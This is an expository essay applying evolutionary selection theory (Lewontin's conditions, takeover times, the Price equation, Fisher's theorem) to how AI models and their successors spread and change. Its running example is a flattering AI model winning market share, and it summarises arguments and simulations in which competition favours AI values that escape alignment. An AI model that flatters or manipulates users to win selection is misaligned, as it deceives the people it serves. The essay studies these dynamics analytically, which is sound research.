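# Selection on designs chosen by intelligent agents

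## Selection among copied AIs and the role of design

In natural selection, heritable traits become more or less common in a population because their carriers survive and reproduce at different rates. Biologists developed the theory for organisms, whose new variants arise by mutation, regardless of whether they will succeed. Firms and AI models also spread at different rates, but somebody designed each of them for a purpose. The question of how much selection can explain their history belongs to evolutionary theory, economics and philosophy, and it has become more pressing as AI systems help design their successors.

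Suppose three companies each sell one AI model, and each model starts with a third of the copies in use. The companies spend their revenue on running more copies. Each quarter, the number of copies of the first model grows by 50% and that of the second by 20%, while that of the third shrinks by 10%. After two quarters, the first model accounts for 50% of all copies, the second for 32% and the third for 18%, although the models themselves haven't changed. If the first model sells well because it flatters users, flattery has become more common in the market, whether or not anyone at the company wanted that.

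Then the third company retires its model and builds another. Its engineers, and the AI systems that work with them, have seen the same sales figures as everyone else. They may imitate the flattery, look for some other advantage, or decide that they would rather lose customers than sell a model that flatters. In each case they are redesigning deliberately, because they predict what a variant will do and choose it for those effects. The mix of models on the market now depends on both selection and deliberate redesign, and it is not obvious which matters more.

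### Lewontin's conditions

The growth of the first model's share looks like natural selection, and there is a standard test for whether it is. The biologist Richard Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, reduced Darwin's argument to three principles:

1. Individuals in a population differ from one another (variation).
2. Different kinds of individual survive and reproduce at different rates (differential fitness).
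3. Parents and offspring correlate in how much they contribute to future generations (heritable fitness).

The principles do not specify a mechanism of inheritance, so it can be cultural as well as genetic. They also do not require scarcity. Two strains of bacteria with more broth than they can use are still under selection if one divides faster. In one of Lewontin's examples, the biochemist Sol Spiegelman and his colleagues supplied a mixture of RNA molecules in a test tube with a copying enzyme. When they added a chemical that inhibits copying, the ordinary RNA took 4.1 minutes to double and a resistant mutant took 2.0. Without the chemical, both doubled every minute. The mutant's advantage therefore depended on both the molecule and its surroundings, just as an AI model's success depends on both the model and the market if it sells well in one market and badly in another.

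Philosophers have since amended the third principle. Suppose tall individuals have more offspring than short ones and height is heritable, but in the next generation height makes no difference to reproduction. Fitness is then not heritable, yet the population has become taller. Peter Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, uses this case to show that offspring need only resemble their parents in the trait itself. Lewontin's later wording also requires only this resemblance. In a passage quoted in *Evolution and Natural Selection*, Lewontin called variation, heredity and differential reproduction "necessary as well as sufficient" for evolution by natural selection.

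Software can meet all three conditions. AI models vary. Their heredity is stricter than any organism's, because a model's weights (the numbers, set in training, that determine its behaviour) can be copied exactly. Heredity also survives some modification, since developers who fine-tune a model, training it further for a narrower task, start from the parent's weights. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) traced this kind of descent among 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, a public repository. Models from the same family resembled each other more than random pairs did, but the comparison used the labels and documentation that developers attach to models, so it is weak evidence about how the models behave.

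Models in the repository also reproduce unequally. IBM's language model Granite 3.1 had 146 recorded derivatives over five generations. Eighteen came directly from IBM's model, and only two of those had derivatives of their own. Chance alone could produce unequal numbers, but part of the cause here is that thirteen of the eighteen were quantizations, compressed versions that are cheaper to run and that developers seldom build on.

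The philosopher Maarten Boudry doubts that evolution will make AI systems selfish, but accepts in *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026) that Darwinian selection works as well in software as in living things.

### Lineage, fitness and generation

When the conditions are applied to AI, a lineage is a design together with all the copies and successors that descend from it. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) uses a narrower notion, a "model tree" whose root is a pretrained model and in which every other model has exactly one parent, the model from which its fine-tuning started. On that definition, a company that trains its next model from scratch starts a new tree, even if the same team reuses its data, code and training methods. The wider notion includes this kind of reuse because it still makes successors resemble their predecessors. Descent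 then becomes a matter of degree. If the third company imitates the first company's model, the result belongs partly to both lineages, much as a model made by merging two models' weights has two parents.

Fitness is the rate at which a design gains copies, funding or successors, relative to its rivals. Kenneth Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, measures it by the computing resources that people allocate to a program's descendants. People might allocate these resources based on performance on a fixed task or on their own judgement after talking with the system. High fitness doesn't imply that a model is good, since it can win resources by flattering its judges as well as by doing good work.

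Fitness is a rate, so the timing of reproduction matters. Godfrey-Smith describes a population in which every individual splits into two, but type A does so after one day and type B after two. Counting offspring per individual shows no difference between the types. Yet A multiplies by 2 each day and B by √2, or about 1.41, so after ten days one A has become 1,024 and one B has become 32. Two AI companies with equally popular models would differ in the same way if one expanded faster than the other.

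A generation is one step of descent. In annual plants the whole population takes that step together, so it makes sense to speak of the population's tenth generation. Human births are spread over time, so, as Godfrey-Smith points out, "generation" has a meaning for individuals and families but not for the population. AI models raise this difficulty for two kinds of step, copying a model and designing its successor. A company can start thousands of copies in an afternoon while the successor is still months away. Anyone who claims that selection takes a certain number of generations therefore has to specify whether they are counting copies or designs.

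### The argument from copied minds

The argument for caring about selection among copied AIs predates current AI. In *If Uploads Come First*, the economist Robin Hanson (1994) imagined that engineers learn to run software models of particular human brains, or "uploads", before anyone can write an artificial intelligence from scratch. Suppose a lender offers to pay for a copy of an upload who works as a contract lawyer. The upload agrees if she thinks the copy could repay the loan and still find its life worth living. The same reasoning applies to each further copy, until wages have dropped to the least that she would accept. Other lawyers lose their jobs, and a large fraction of those who remain are copies of her.

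The profession's values shift towards those of the few capable people who were most willing to work for little, because its membership changes and not because anyone changes their mind. Hanson thinks that Darwinian evolution of values has long been too slow to matter much among humans, because society changes faster than generations pass. It would matter among uploads, since they multiply as fast as factories can build hardware and need neither childhood nor training. Uploads that copied themselves without restraint would be numerous for a while and then run out of money. Over many rounds of copying, the values that spread would be those that bring a copy lineage the highest long-term financial return, and leisure would survive only to the extent that it raises that return.

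Carl Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, argued that competition would also favour groups of related copies that readily sacrifice themselves for the group. A 2010 talk, *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence*, extended the argument from brain emulations to intelligent programs in general.

- People or AI systems can copy a capable AI cheaply, and the copies inherit its values.
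- AI systems differ in their values, and some of these differences affect how many copies or successors a system gets.
- No one is in a position to stop the variants that gain more copies from spreading.
- So, given enough time, the most common values will depend more on competition than on how well anyone aligned a particular system.

Most work on AI safety aims to align systems, which means making them pursue what their designers intend. If the argument is right, aligning one system, or most of them, does not determine what the population will be like later. For the same reason, *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) holds that making some AIs safe leaves a risk of bad outcomes.

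The second premise is the least secure. Values that don't make a system less competitive can spread along with the traits that make it successful, and customers may pay more for a system they can trust. The third premise can also fail. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Guive Assadi names three things that could each restrain competition: a world government, strong coordination among many parties, and defences so good that a community can ignore its rivals. If none of these exists, Assadi finds it hard to see what would prevent an "evolutionary future", in which competition moves the world in a direction that almost no one would have chosen. The definition leaves open whether such a future would be bad.

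### Design and selection as explanations

The argument so far takes the variants as given, but the three companies can also anticipate which models will sell and design accordingly. The lenders and uploads in Hanson's 1994 scenario could also plan ahead, and Hanson concluded that this foresight would speed up selection. Investors would seek out capable people with extreme and pliable values, since they would be the most likely to repay, so values would evolve faster than under biological evolution, which has no foresight. But designers who can see where competition leads might equally try to avoid that outcome. The argument from copied minds does not by itself establish which kind of foresight would prevail.

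Models on Hugging Face already show signs of developers' choices. Laufer and colleagues found that models fine-tuned from the same parent were on average more similar to each other than to the parent. Random copying errors would produce the opposite pattern, so the changes tend to run in a common direction. Licences, for instance, differed in about 15% of 320,065 parent-child pairs, and 84% of those changes fit a single ordering that runs broadly from restrictive terms to permissive ones. The models still fit Lewontin's scheme. Godfrey-Smith holds that natural selection can act on variation that is already directed towards what works, but adds that it "may have less explanatory importance" there. The dispute is therefore more about how much of the outcome selection explains than about whether it occurs.

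Ramana Kumar's online essay *Intelligence or Evolution?* reduces that dispute to two very general explanations of how the future turns out: someone wanted it that way, or selective forces favoured it. Kumar then makes the two mutually exclusive, so that either someone was trying to produce the outcome or no one was. The first explanation is supported by how often people bring about what they want by planning. The second is supported by the fact that the world looks more like a competitive marketplace than a single decision-maker, and much of its past fits that description. Assadi gives the spread of agriculture as an example, an outcome that probably few people would have chosen. Early farmers were worse nourished and more diseased than hunter-gatherers, but their land fed more people, and over thousands of years they displaced the foragers or forced them to take up farming.

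In reply to Kumar's essay, one commenter asked how "evolution" differs from a market, and said that markets contain selection by intelligence, since a customer who buys a coffee has picked the seller. Markets therefore seem to combine evolution with intelligent choice. Kumar answered that "evolution" was meant to include markets, and to contrast with a unified agent bringing about what it wants. Another commenter asked why the answer could not be both. Kumar suggested that "both" really favours evolution, because it implies that no intelligence ever makes selective forces irrelevant.

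Kumar's answer gives a workable rule for the three companies. Every customer, investor and engineer wanted something, and someone chose to build each model, but nobody need have aimed for the flattering model to reach a 50% share. However, the rule can only sort outcomes after the fact. It can't be used to work out how much of the result changes when the engineers become better at prediction, and when the answer is "both", design and selection can contribute in very different proportions.

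Whether copying or redesign changes the population more in a given time depends on how much the rivals differ in fitness, how long each round of copying or redesign takes, and how large a change designers can make at once. In the example, copying alone took the first model from a third of the market to half in two quarters, but one good redesign by a rival might undo that gain in a single release.

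Speed doesn't settle what selection acts on when designers plan ahead. If all three companies can build a flattering model within a month, flattery no longer determines which of them succeed. The companies may still differ in how well they forecast, what they refuse to build and how much of themselves they try to preserve in a successor. Harris notes that an advanced AI might design descendants that have little in common with it after a single generation. Resemblance in code or manner would then be a poor guide to what, if anything, a lineage passes on.

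Replies to Kumar disagree sharply about whether chosen values would survive. One commenter claimed that Darwinian evolution would not occur among superintelligences. The commenter argued that such systems could store their goals with error-correcting codes, which detect and repair copying mistakes with very little overhead, and would design improvements far more effectively than mutation could find them. Another replied that storing goals faithfully does not keep them stable while a system's reasoning changes. The first commenter expected at most a few upgrades to put goals at risk, and thought a system would accept one only if it brought a large gain in intelligence for a small change in goals. That estimate assumes that the system finishes upgrading before it spreads. If rivals keep releasing better models, systems would face the same trade-off at every release.

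## Blind and deliberate variation, unplanned and planned selection

The commenter who expected superintelligences to escape Darwinian evolution relied on a contrast between design and mutation, which produces improvements only by accident. Biologists make the same contrast when they call mutation "blind". Readers can easily mistake "blind" for "random", and engineers also rely on luck and make guesses that fail, so the difference between blind and deliberate variation must be defined precisely.

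### What "blind" means

Variation is blind if the chance that a variant arises does not depend on whether it would succeed. Jon Elster, in *Ulysses and the Sirens*, compares mutations to misprints. Breaking the typesetter's glasses will cause more misprints, but nobody can make misprints more likely specifically where they would correct a factual error in the previous edition. Similarly, X-rays raise the overall mutation rate and some chemicals favour particular changes in DNA, but neither favours the mutations an organism needs.

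The philosopher Maria Kronfeldner (2009), in *Darwinian 'blind' hypothesis formation revisited*, uses Elliott Sober's formal definition of directed variation. Let *u* be the probability that type *A* changes into type *a*, and *v* the probability of the reverse change. Variation is directed towards *a* if *u* is greater than *v* because *a* is fitter than *A*. Otherwise it is undirected, which is what biologists mean by "blind".

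Variation can be lopsided and still be blind, as long as the more common variants don't arise more often because they are likely to succeed. Suppose a training method turns candid AI models into flattering ones three times as often as it does the reverse. The variation is blind if the method would have the same effect in a market where flattery drove customers away, but directed if engineers use the method because flattery attracts customers. One can test for blindness by asking whether different variants would arise if different traits led to success.

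Blind variation doesn't have to be random. *Creativity and Discovery as Blind Variation* (2015) gives the example of a radar sweep, which covers every direction in a fixed order whether or not there is anything to find. Blind variation can also be uneven, since some regions of a genome mutate more often than others, and it can be limited to certain variants. Kronfeldner mentions animals with a half-evolved wing, whose descendants will not grow an arm in its place. The animals' ancestry sets that limit, whether or not an arm would be useful now.

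The psychologist Donald Campbell applied the idea to thinking in a 1960 paper, *Blind Variation and Selective Retention in Creative Thought as in Other Knowledge Processes*. Campbell argued that people learn new things by producing trial ideas and keeping those that work. In a passage quoted in *Universal Selection Theory*, Campbell called this process fundamental to "all genuine increases in knowledge". Simonton, who had equated blind with random in earlier work, points out in *The Blind-Variation and Selective-Retention Theory of Creativity* (2022) that Campbell never required the trials to be random. But Campbell did write that correct trials are no more likely than incorrect ones, and Kronfeldner considers that wording misleading because it suggests that all trials must be equally probable.

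Campbell later explained "blind" as "unjustified", a much weaker condition that requires only that whoever produces an idea does not yet know whether it will work. When the chemist August Kekulé proposed that the benzene molecule forms a ring, his guess was unjustified because nobody could be sure it was right. But it was also directed, because his knowledge of chemistry suggested the ring. The same knowledge served to check the idea, so what produced the hypothesis overlapped with what selected it. Simonton's recent work turns the weaker condition into a scale, on which a trial is blinder the less its author knows beforehand about its usefulness. James Watson, for example, knew that one of four ways of arranging the bases inside the DNA double helix had to fit, which gave each a prior chance of about one in four.

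The biologists' definition is more useful for comparing selection with design. Under Campbell's later definition, nearly everything an engineer tries for the first time counts as blind, so the word no longer distinguishes an engineer's attempts from mutations.

### Guided variation and foresight

Variation can be directed without anyone looking far ahead. In *Culture and the Evolutionary Process* (1985), Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson modelled people who learn a habit or technique from others, change it in a consistent direction through their own trial and error or reasoning, and pass on the changed version. They called this guided variation. In *If we are all cultural Darwinians what's the fuss about?* (2015), Acerbi and Mesoudi contrast it with "content bias", in which people compare existing variants and adopt the one they prefer.

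Suppose a hundred companies all sell the same candid model. If each one notices that slightly warmer answers bring more sales and adjusts its own model accordingly, the whole market becomes more flattering within a few releases, even if no company fails and there is no flattering model to copy. This is guided variation, which doesn't require the models to differ at the start. Content bias, like natural selection, can only act on variety that already exists in a population, so it would change nothing among identical models. Acerbi and Mesoudi conclude that guided variation isn't a form of selection.

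These companies still only react to last quarter's sales. Deliberate redesign also involves prediction, and Elster's account of natural selection shows what prediction adds. Elster treats a population as a machine that receives small mutations one at a time. A mutation spreads if it immediately increases reproduction and disappears if it doesn't. The population improves until it reaches a local maximum, where every available mutation would make it worse, and it stays there even if a much better design exists a few steps away.

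Natural selection cannot pass up an immediate improvement to get a larger one later. Suppose form A of a protein can mutate into B, which is better, or C, which is better still, but B cannot mutate into C. If B arises first, it spreads, and the population loses its route to C. A planner would hold out for C. Natural selection also cannot accept a temporary loss for a later gain. If B is worse than A but is the only route from A to C, B dies out before C can appear. A planner would accept B to reach C.

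Elster's simplest human example of an indirect strategy is investment, which means taking one step back to take two forward. Suppose an AI company that grows by 20% a quarter could stop growing for two quarters and build a model that then grows by 60% a quarter. At the end of the third quarter it would be 1.6 times its original size, against 1.73 times if it had not stopped. By the end of the fourth it would be ahead, at 2.56 times against 2.07. If one company invested this way, its rival did not, and competition eliminated the smaller of the two at the end of each quarter, the investing company would be gone before it could pull ahead. Foresight therefore helps only a company that has enough money, or weak enough rivals, to survive while it is behind.

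Elster accepts that natural selection can find the best design. When the environment changes, an organ that evolved for one purpose may serve another, and a population can reach a better design that way. But this happens by luck, while people have a general ability to plan such routes, so it is their failures to do so that need explaining. The contrast is somewhat too sharp, because Elster leaves out genetic drift, the chance changes in gene frequency that sometimes carry a small population through a worse intermediate form. Elster also accepts that the ability to plan is a product of natural selection.

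### Who proposes and who decides

Blindness concerns where variants come from. Who decides which variants spread, if anyone does, is a separate matter, although people often run the two together when they oppose "evolution" to "design". A pigeon breeder can't choose which mutations occur but does choose which birds have offspring. An entrepreneur chooses every feature of a product but can't choose how many people will buy it. There are four combinations:

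| | No one decides which variants spread (unplanned selection) | An agent decides which variants spread (planned selection) |
|---|---|---|
| **Blind variation** | Wild species | Traditional breeding |
| **Deliberate variation** | Firms in a market | Engineering under one owner |

The market is the most important case for AI. Under Kumar's rule, market selection is unplanned, even if each purchase is deliberate, because no one sets the resulting market shares.

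The same design often goes through two of these cases. A company might train ten candidate models, compare them and release the best, which is engineering under one owner. The released model then competes with models from other companies, which chose theirs in a similar way. Each company has full control over the choice among its own candidates but very little over which companies survive this competition.

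Unlike wild species, designers can still affect the outcome by refusing to produce a variant. If all three companies in the earlier example refused to build a flattering model, customers would have none to select. If only two refused, the third would get the customers who want flattery. In breeding, a single agent can stop a trait from spreading without knowing how to design anything.

### Four hard cases

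Engineers train most AI models by gradient descent, which directs variation without foresight and so is neither blind nor deliberate. The procedure calculates how a model's error would change if each weight changed slightly, then moves all the weights a little in the direction that reduces the error. Suppose a model has a single weight w and its error is (w − 3)². At w = 0 the error is 9, and a small step might take w to 0.6, where the error is 5.76. A blind procedure with steps of the same size would step to −0.6 just as often, raising the error to 12.96, and some form of selection would have to remove the result. Gradient descent never takes that step, though it would if the engineers changed the error to (w + 3)², so the variation is directed. But the procedure follows only the slope at its present position, much like Elster's machine, and where the error has several valleys it can settle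 in a shallow one. Any planning is done by the engineers who chose the measure of error.

Imitation is awkward for a different reason, which is that an accurate copy isn't a new variant. Suppose the third company copies the first company's model because it sells, without understanding why. It would have copied the second company's model if that company had been in the lead, so its choice depends on what succeeds. Acerbi and Mesoudi group the imitation of successful people with content bias, because it makes a trait more common without changing it. By copying, the third company is taking part in selection. Since it doesn't know what made the model popular, it will also spread features that had nothing to do with the model's popularity. Any mistakes it makes in copying are new variants, and they are blind.

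In A/B testing, a company shows two versions of a product to randomly chosen groups of users and keeps the version that does better on some measure, such as how many users return the next day. The randomness affects only who sees which version. The variation is deliberate if a designer built one version expecting it to do better. It is blind if, for example, a program generated forty shades of a button and would have generated the same shades whatever the measure.

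Selection can be planned for one trait and unplanned for another, so each trait has to be judged separately. In an A/B test, a company may plan to select for return visits by measuring them and keeping the versions that increase them. If flattering answers bring users back, a long series of these tests will also make the product more flattering, even though no one set flattery as a goal. A breeder who selects for one trait may likewise change others without meaning to.

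In the last case, a language model proposes edits to a program and an automatic test accepts or rejects them, as in some AI systems that search for better code. Random edits nearly always break a program, but a language model's edits often work because it has learned from human-written code what a sensible change looks like. That alone doesn't make its proposals directed in the biologists' sense. If the model has no information about the test, it will propose the same edits whatever the test requires. As with the half-evolved wing, past selection has narrowed the range of variants, but the variants don't depend on what would succeed now. Once the model can read the test or the results of earlier attempts, its proposals change with the test, and the variation is directed. The variation is also deliberate to the extent that the model predicts what an edit will do and proposes it for that reason.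 In either case, whoever wrote the test planned the selection.

### Foresight as trial and error

Campbell would have called even the well-informed language model blind. *Blind Variation as Heuristics that May Fail?* quotes him on a much earlier program, Herbert Simon's Logic Theorist, which searched for proofs in logic. One of its rules was to keep any transformation that made a proposition more similar to the one it was trying to prove. Campbell held that such a rule embodies wisdom already gained, and that a program following it still searches blindly to the extent that the rule may fail.

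This was part of a general objection to treating foresight as an alternative to trial and error. If engineers know that flattery sells, they discover nothing new by building a flattering model. Campbell argued in 1960 that whenever they do discover something, they have gone "beyond the limits of foresight or prescience". In *Variations in Variation and Selection*, Bickhard and Campbell (2003) extend the argument to the source of foresight. If a process regularly meets some requirement and current selection isn't the reason, either it is lucky or something has guided it. The guidance must in turn be either lucky or a product of earlier selection. Since luck can't explain regular success, all reliable foresight must rest on past variation and selection. *The Principle of Blind Variation* applies this to everyday problems, where people expect some things to work because they remember earlier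 successes and failures.

Campbell called the resulting internal mechanisms "vicarious selectors" because they select in place of natural selection. Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, builds a theory of values on them. An animal that spits out a bitter berry has rejected a food that might have killed it. The bitter taste takes the place of death by poisoning and does the animal far less harm. Selectors that evolved later can reject an action further in advance. Pain makes an animal withdraw from a thorn bush, but an animal that can imagine the pain avoids stepping into the bush at all. Heylighen holds that values began as selectors of this kind, which represent inside an organism the requirements that natural selection imposes on it.

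The philosopher Daniel Dennett gave the idea its best-known form in *Darwin's Dangerous Idea* (1995), which sorts creatures by where their trials take place. Darwinian creatures have fixed behaviour and die if it is wrong. Skinnerian creatures, named after the psychologist B. F. Skinner, try out different actions and repeat those that bring a reward, provided that the first mistake isn't fatal. Popperian creatures, named after the philosopher Karl Popper, try out actions in an internal model of their surroundings, so they can reject a fatal action without taking it. Simonton uses the contrast between Skinnerian and Popperian creatures to distinguish tests against the observed world from tests against a mental representation of it.

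Campbell's account of where foresight comes from is plausible, but it doesn't make the engineers' present proposals blind. Kronfeldner grants that scientists owe their knowledge to earlier trial and error, but replies that this explains only why they have it. The knowledge still makes useful hypotheses likelier to occur to them because they would be useful, and mutation has no such bias. Past selection of a scientist's beliefs also produced the knowledge that now both suggests and tests the next one, while the trees that giraffes feed on were not produced by past selection of giraffes. If Campbell's claim is only that new ideas can fail, Kronfeldner accepts it but thinks it explains very little. *Universal Selection Theory*, which defends Campbell's approach, admits that the approach can be stated so that it is true by definition.

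The remaining difference between blind and deliberate variation is where trials happen and what determines their outcome. Suppose that one in twenty of the designs a company thinks of would outsell its current model, and that trying a design on the market takes three months. If the company launched designs indiscriminately, it would need twenty launches on average, or five years, to find a better one. Now suppose its engineers can predict whether a design will outsell the current model, with 80% accuracy for good and bad designs alike. Out of a hundred designs, four of the five good ones pass this check, along with nineteen of the ninety-five bad ones. Roughly one launch in six then succeeds, and the search takes about a year and a half. On average, the company considers twenty-five designs, drops nineteen before launch and launches six, of which five fail.

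The company still proceeds by trial and error, but most of its errors now cost little. Heylighen similarly describes machine learning as a way of automating selection so that developers needn't wait for the market to eliminate inferior technology. However, the company now selects designs by a predicted result instead of a real one. In the example, it abandons one good design in five and never learns that the design was good. Vicarious selectors are also fallible, as when an animal eats a poisonous fruit that tastes sweet. Natural selection removes animals that systematically make such mistakes, and a market may do the same to companies with poor forecasts. But the market can only correct forecasts about designs that someone has launched.

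Heylighen thinks that current AI systems' preferences are all acquired, because the systems haven't developed selectors of their own through a struggle for survival. Users select them for usefulness, so Heylighen expects them to become submissive and flattering and sees no reason for them to seek power. That conclusion depends on users continuing to determine which systems spread and rewarding only usefulness. The A/B tests show that selection for one thing can favour another.

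An internal test also need not apply the market's criteria. The selectors that Heylighen describes evolved as substitutes for natural selection, so they tend to reject what natural selection would have rejected. But if the engineers at the third company refuse to build a flattering model because they foresee that it would sell by manipulating people, they reject a design that they expect the market to favor.

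## How fast selection among copies changes a population

A company that refuses to build a model it expects would sell is hurt sooner if a rival's more successful design spreads faster. A short formula from population genetics gives the rate of spread using only the design's starting share and its advantage over its rivals in each generation.

### Takeover time

Suppose a variant leaves 1 + s successors for every one that a rival leaves, where s is its advantage per generation. The variant's spread is easiest to follow through its odds, which are its share of the population divided by the share of everything else. A share of one half gives odds of 1, and a share of one in a million gives odds of about 0.000001. Each generation multiplies the odds by 1 + s. In the example of the three companies, the first model grew by 50% a quarter and the second by 20%, so the odds of the first against the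 second rose by a factor of 1.5/1.2, or 1.25, each quarter.

The takeover time is the number of generations a fitter variant needs to grow from rare to common. If it starts with a share p and "common" means half the population, the takeover time is

t = ln((1 − p)/p) / ln(1 + s).

For a variant that starts at one in a million, the numerator is 13.8. The denominator is 0.00995 for an advantage of 1% and 0.405 for an advantage of 50%.

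| Advantage per generation | Generations to reach one half | If a generation lasts a day | If a generation lasts a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | about 1,388 | 3.8 years | 116 years |
| 50% | about 34 | 34 days | 2.8 years |

The table holds the advantage per generation fixed, which may make short generations look more powerful than they are. A 1% advantage with daily generations compounds to 35% a month, so it is equivalent to a 35% advantage with monthly generations. Shorter generations speed up a takeover only if the variant keeps its full advantage in each one.

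The time needed depends on the logarithm of the starting share, so a variant that starts at one in a thousand still needs half as long as one that starts at one in a million. The rarer variant is too rare to notice for most of that time. With a 1% advantage, it takes 927 of the 1,388 generations to reach a share of 1%.

A company can skip much of this wait by moving all its customers to a new model. If it has 10% of the market, the model starts at that share and needs only 221 more generations at a 1% advantage, or between five and six at a 50% advantage. Mutations have no such head start. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) calls the delay due to initial rarity the "seed penalty".

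The formula also assumes that s stays constant. If conditions fluctuate, a variant may gain in some generations and lose in others, and its long-run success depends on its average logarithmic growth. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) simulates AI lineages under changing conditions. The lineages differ in how many of their copies help humans at some cost to their own replication. Occasional shocks destroy any copies that people don't restore, and people prefer to restore the helpful ones. People also restrict the unhelpful copies at first, but later lift the restrictions.

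Over the next 50 AI generations, the average helpful share was at least 0.87 in all three cases that Lo and Zhao simulated, although selection was moving it towards 0.48, 0.38 and 0.20. The median time to come within 0.05 of those values ranged from 600 to 2,200 generations, or about 1.6 to 6 years if a generation lasted a day. The parameters are illustrative, but anyone who checked the population soon after the restrictions ended would have had little warning of how far the helpful share would fall.

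### Copying time and turnover

A company can copy a model onto another machine in minutes. If a generation lasted ten minutes, a variant with a 50% advantage would go from one in a million to half the market in under six hours. This doesn't happen, because a copy needs a computer to run on and someone who wants its output. A lineage gains share only as people reallocate computing power and customers change suppliers. The rate of these changes, called turnover, sets the length of a generation for most purposes.

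Suppose a tenth of customers reconsider their choice of model each month, and all of them pick the new model. The old models keep 90% of their remaining customers each month, so the new one takes almost seven months to reach half the market, no matter how fast it can be copied.

New hardware lets a lineage gain share without displacing others. *Data Insights*, a 2026 series from the research group Epoch AI, estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Epoch AI sees some evidence of a further slowdown, but it isn't statistically significant. Total computing capacity, which includes older chips, grew 2.6-fold in a year.

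At that rate, 62% of the capacity at the end of a year is new. A design that got every new chip could go from almost nothing to half of all capacity in just under nine months, even if no one switched off any copies of its rivals. Capacity for running AI agents grew faster, 4.6-fold in a year, which would cut the time to about five and a half months. These are extreme cases, since rival designs get new chips too. A design that got a tenth of the new chips would have only 6% of total capacity after a year.

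Real companies have gained share this way. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew around fourfold a year, and that both OpenAI and Anthropic outgrew the industry in 2025. If a company's capacity grew fourfold a year while the industry's grew 2.6-fold, its share would rise by about half each year, from 10% to 15% and then to 24%. That is fast for an industry but very slow compared with copying a file.

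Turnover can be much faster inside a company. An operator that owns its machines can replace a model with its successor on all of them within days, regardless of which model is more popular. This is planned selection, because one agent makes the decision. The slower figures apply to competition between companies, where customers may have to finish contracts and rewrite software before they can switch.

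### The Price equation

Takeover time describes the spread of a single variant. People usually care more about the average of a trait, such as how candid the models on the market are. That average can change because some variants spread faster than others, or because a successor differs from its predecessor. In 1972, the geneticist George Price published an equation that separates these two causes. Harris derives it as follows.

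Let x be a design's share of the population, f its fitness and z its score on the trait. Write f̄ for the average fitness in the population and z′ for the average score of the design's successors. After one round of selection the design's share is x·f/f̄, and its successors score z′, so the new average is the sum of x·(f/f̄)·z′ over all designs. Subtracting the old average and rearranging gives

change in average z = Cov(f/f̄, z) + Σ x·(f/f̄)·(z′ − z).

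The covariance is the selection term. It is positive if designs that score high on the trait tend to have above-average fitness, negative if they tend to have below-average fitness, and zero if the trait and fitness are unrelated. The sum is the transmission term, which covers every change between a design and its successors, whether a mutation or an engineer produced it. Each change counts in proportion to the design's share after selection, so a redesign moves the average more at a successful company than at an unsuccessful one.

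Suppose two designs, one flattering and one candid, are equally common. The flattering design has a fitness of 1.2 and scores 0.4 for candour, and the candid design has a fitness of 0.8 and scores 0.6. Average fitness is 1 and average candour is 0.50. The covariance between fitness and candour is ½(0.2)(−0.1) + ½(−0.2)(0.1), or −0.02, so selection among copies lowers average candour by 0.02. Any further change depends on what the owners do when they build successors.

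| What the owners do | Selection term | Transmission term | New average candour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave both designs unchanged | −0.02 | 0 | 0.48 |
| Raise candour by 0.05 in both | −0.02 | +0.05 | 0.53 |
| Candid design's owners copy the flattering one | −0.02 | −0.08 | 0.40 |

If every owner raises candour by 0.05, the market becomes more candid even though selection favours flattery. A rise of 0.02 would be enough to hold the average steady. Copying the winner has a larger effect. It lowers candour by 0.2 in the 40% of the population that still descends from the candid design, so the average falls to 0.40 at once. Under selection alone, the odds of the flattering design multiply by 1.5 each generation, and the average takes about seven generations to fall to 0.41.

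The equation is an identity, so it holds for any numbers and can't be used to predict anything without the fitnesses and the redesigns. The split also depends on which design counts as the parent. In the table, each company's old model is the parent of its new one. If the flattering model counts as the parent of every successor instead, its fitness is 2 and the candid model's is 0. The selection term then accounts for the whole fall of 0.10, which fits Acerbi and Mesoudi's view that imitating success is a form of selection. Candour falls by the same amount either way, so people who agree about what happened in a market can still disagree about how much of it was selection.

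### Fisher's theorem and the supply of differences

The trait in the Price equation can be fitness itself, in which case the covariance term becomes the variance in fitness. If successors are exact copies, the transmission term is zero, so average fitness rises each generation by the variance in fitness divided by average fitness. This is a version of the fundamental theorem of natural selection, which the geneticist Ronald Fisher published in 1930.

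In the example, fitness has a variance of 0.04 and an average of 1, so the average rises to 1.04 in the first generation. By the tenth, the flattering design makes up 98% of the population and average fitness is 1.193, but the next generation adds only about 0.002. The average can never exceed 1.2, the fitness of the better design. Selection slows because it removes the differences in fitness that it depends on, and it stops when every remaining design is equally fit.

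For average fitness to rise further, the population needs new variants. Suppose a new design has a fitness of 1.5 when the rest of the market has reached 1.2. At a 1% share, it raises average fitness by less than 0.001 per generation, but at 50% it raises it by 0.017. In living things, new variants come from mutation, and most mutations that affect fitness reduce it, so the transmission term usually works against selection, whereas designers can make it positive. They also have a reason to keep supplying new variants, since a company whose model is no better than its rivals' can gain share by building a better one.

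Designers can remove differences in fitness as well as create them. If the owners of the candid design copy the flattering one, every design has a fitness of 1.2 and selection on fitness stops after a single generation. When designs improve without displacing one another, the market can change a great deal while market shares hardly move. Fisher's theorem also doesn't predict average fitness when redesign is large and frequent, and according to Harris, self-designing AIs are far outside the conditions in which it applies.

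### Haldane's cost of selection

Selection may also be unable to change many traits at once, as geneticist J. B. S. Haldane's 1957 paper "The Cost of Natural Selection" argues (reprinted in Haldane, 1990). In England's industrial regions, soot had blackened the tree trunks where peppered moths rest, and birds were eating the pale moths, sometimes halving their frequency in a day. If ten other independent traits had been under equally strong selection, only one in 1,024 of the original type would have survived, and the species would presumably have died out, though it could have survived the same ten episodes of selection in different centuries.

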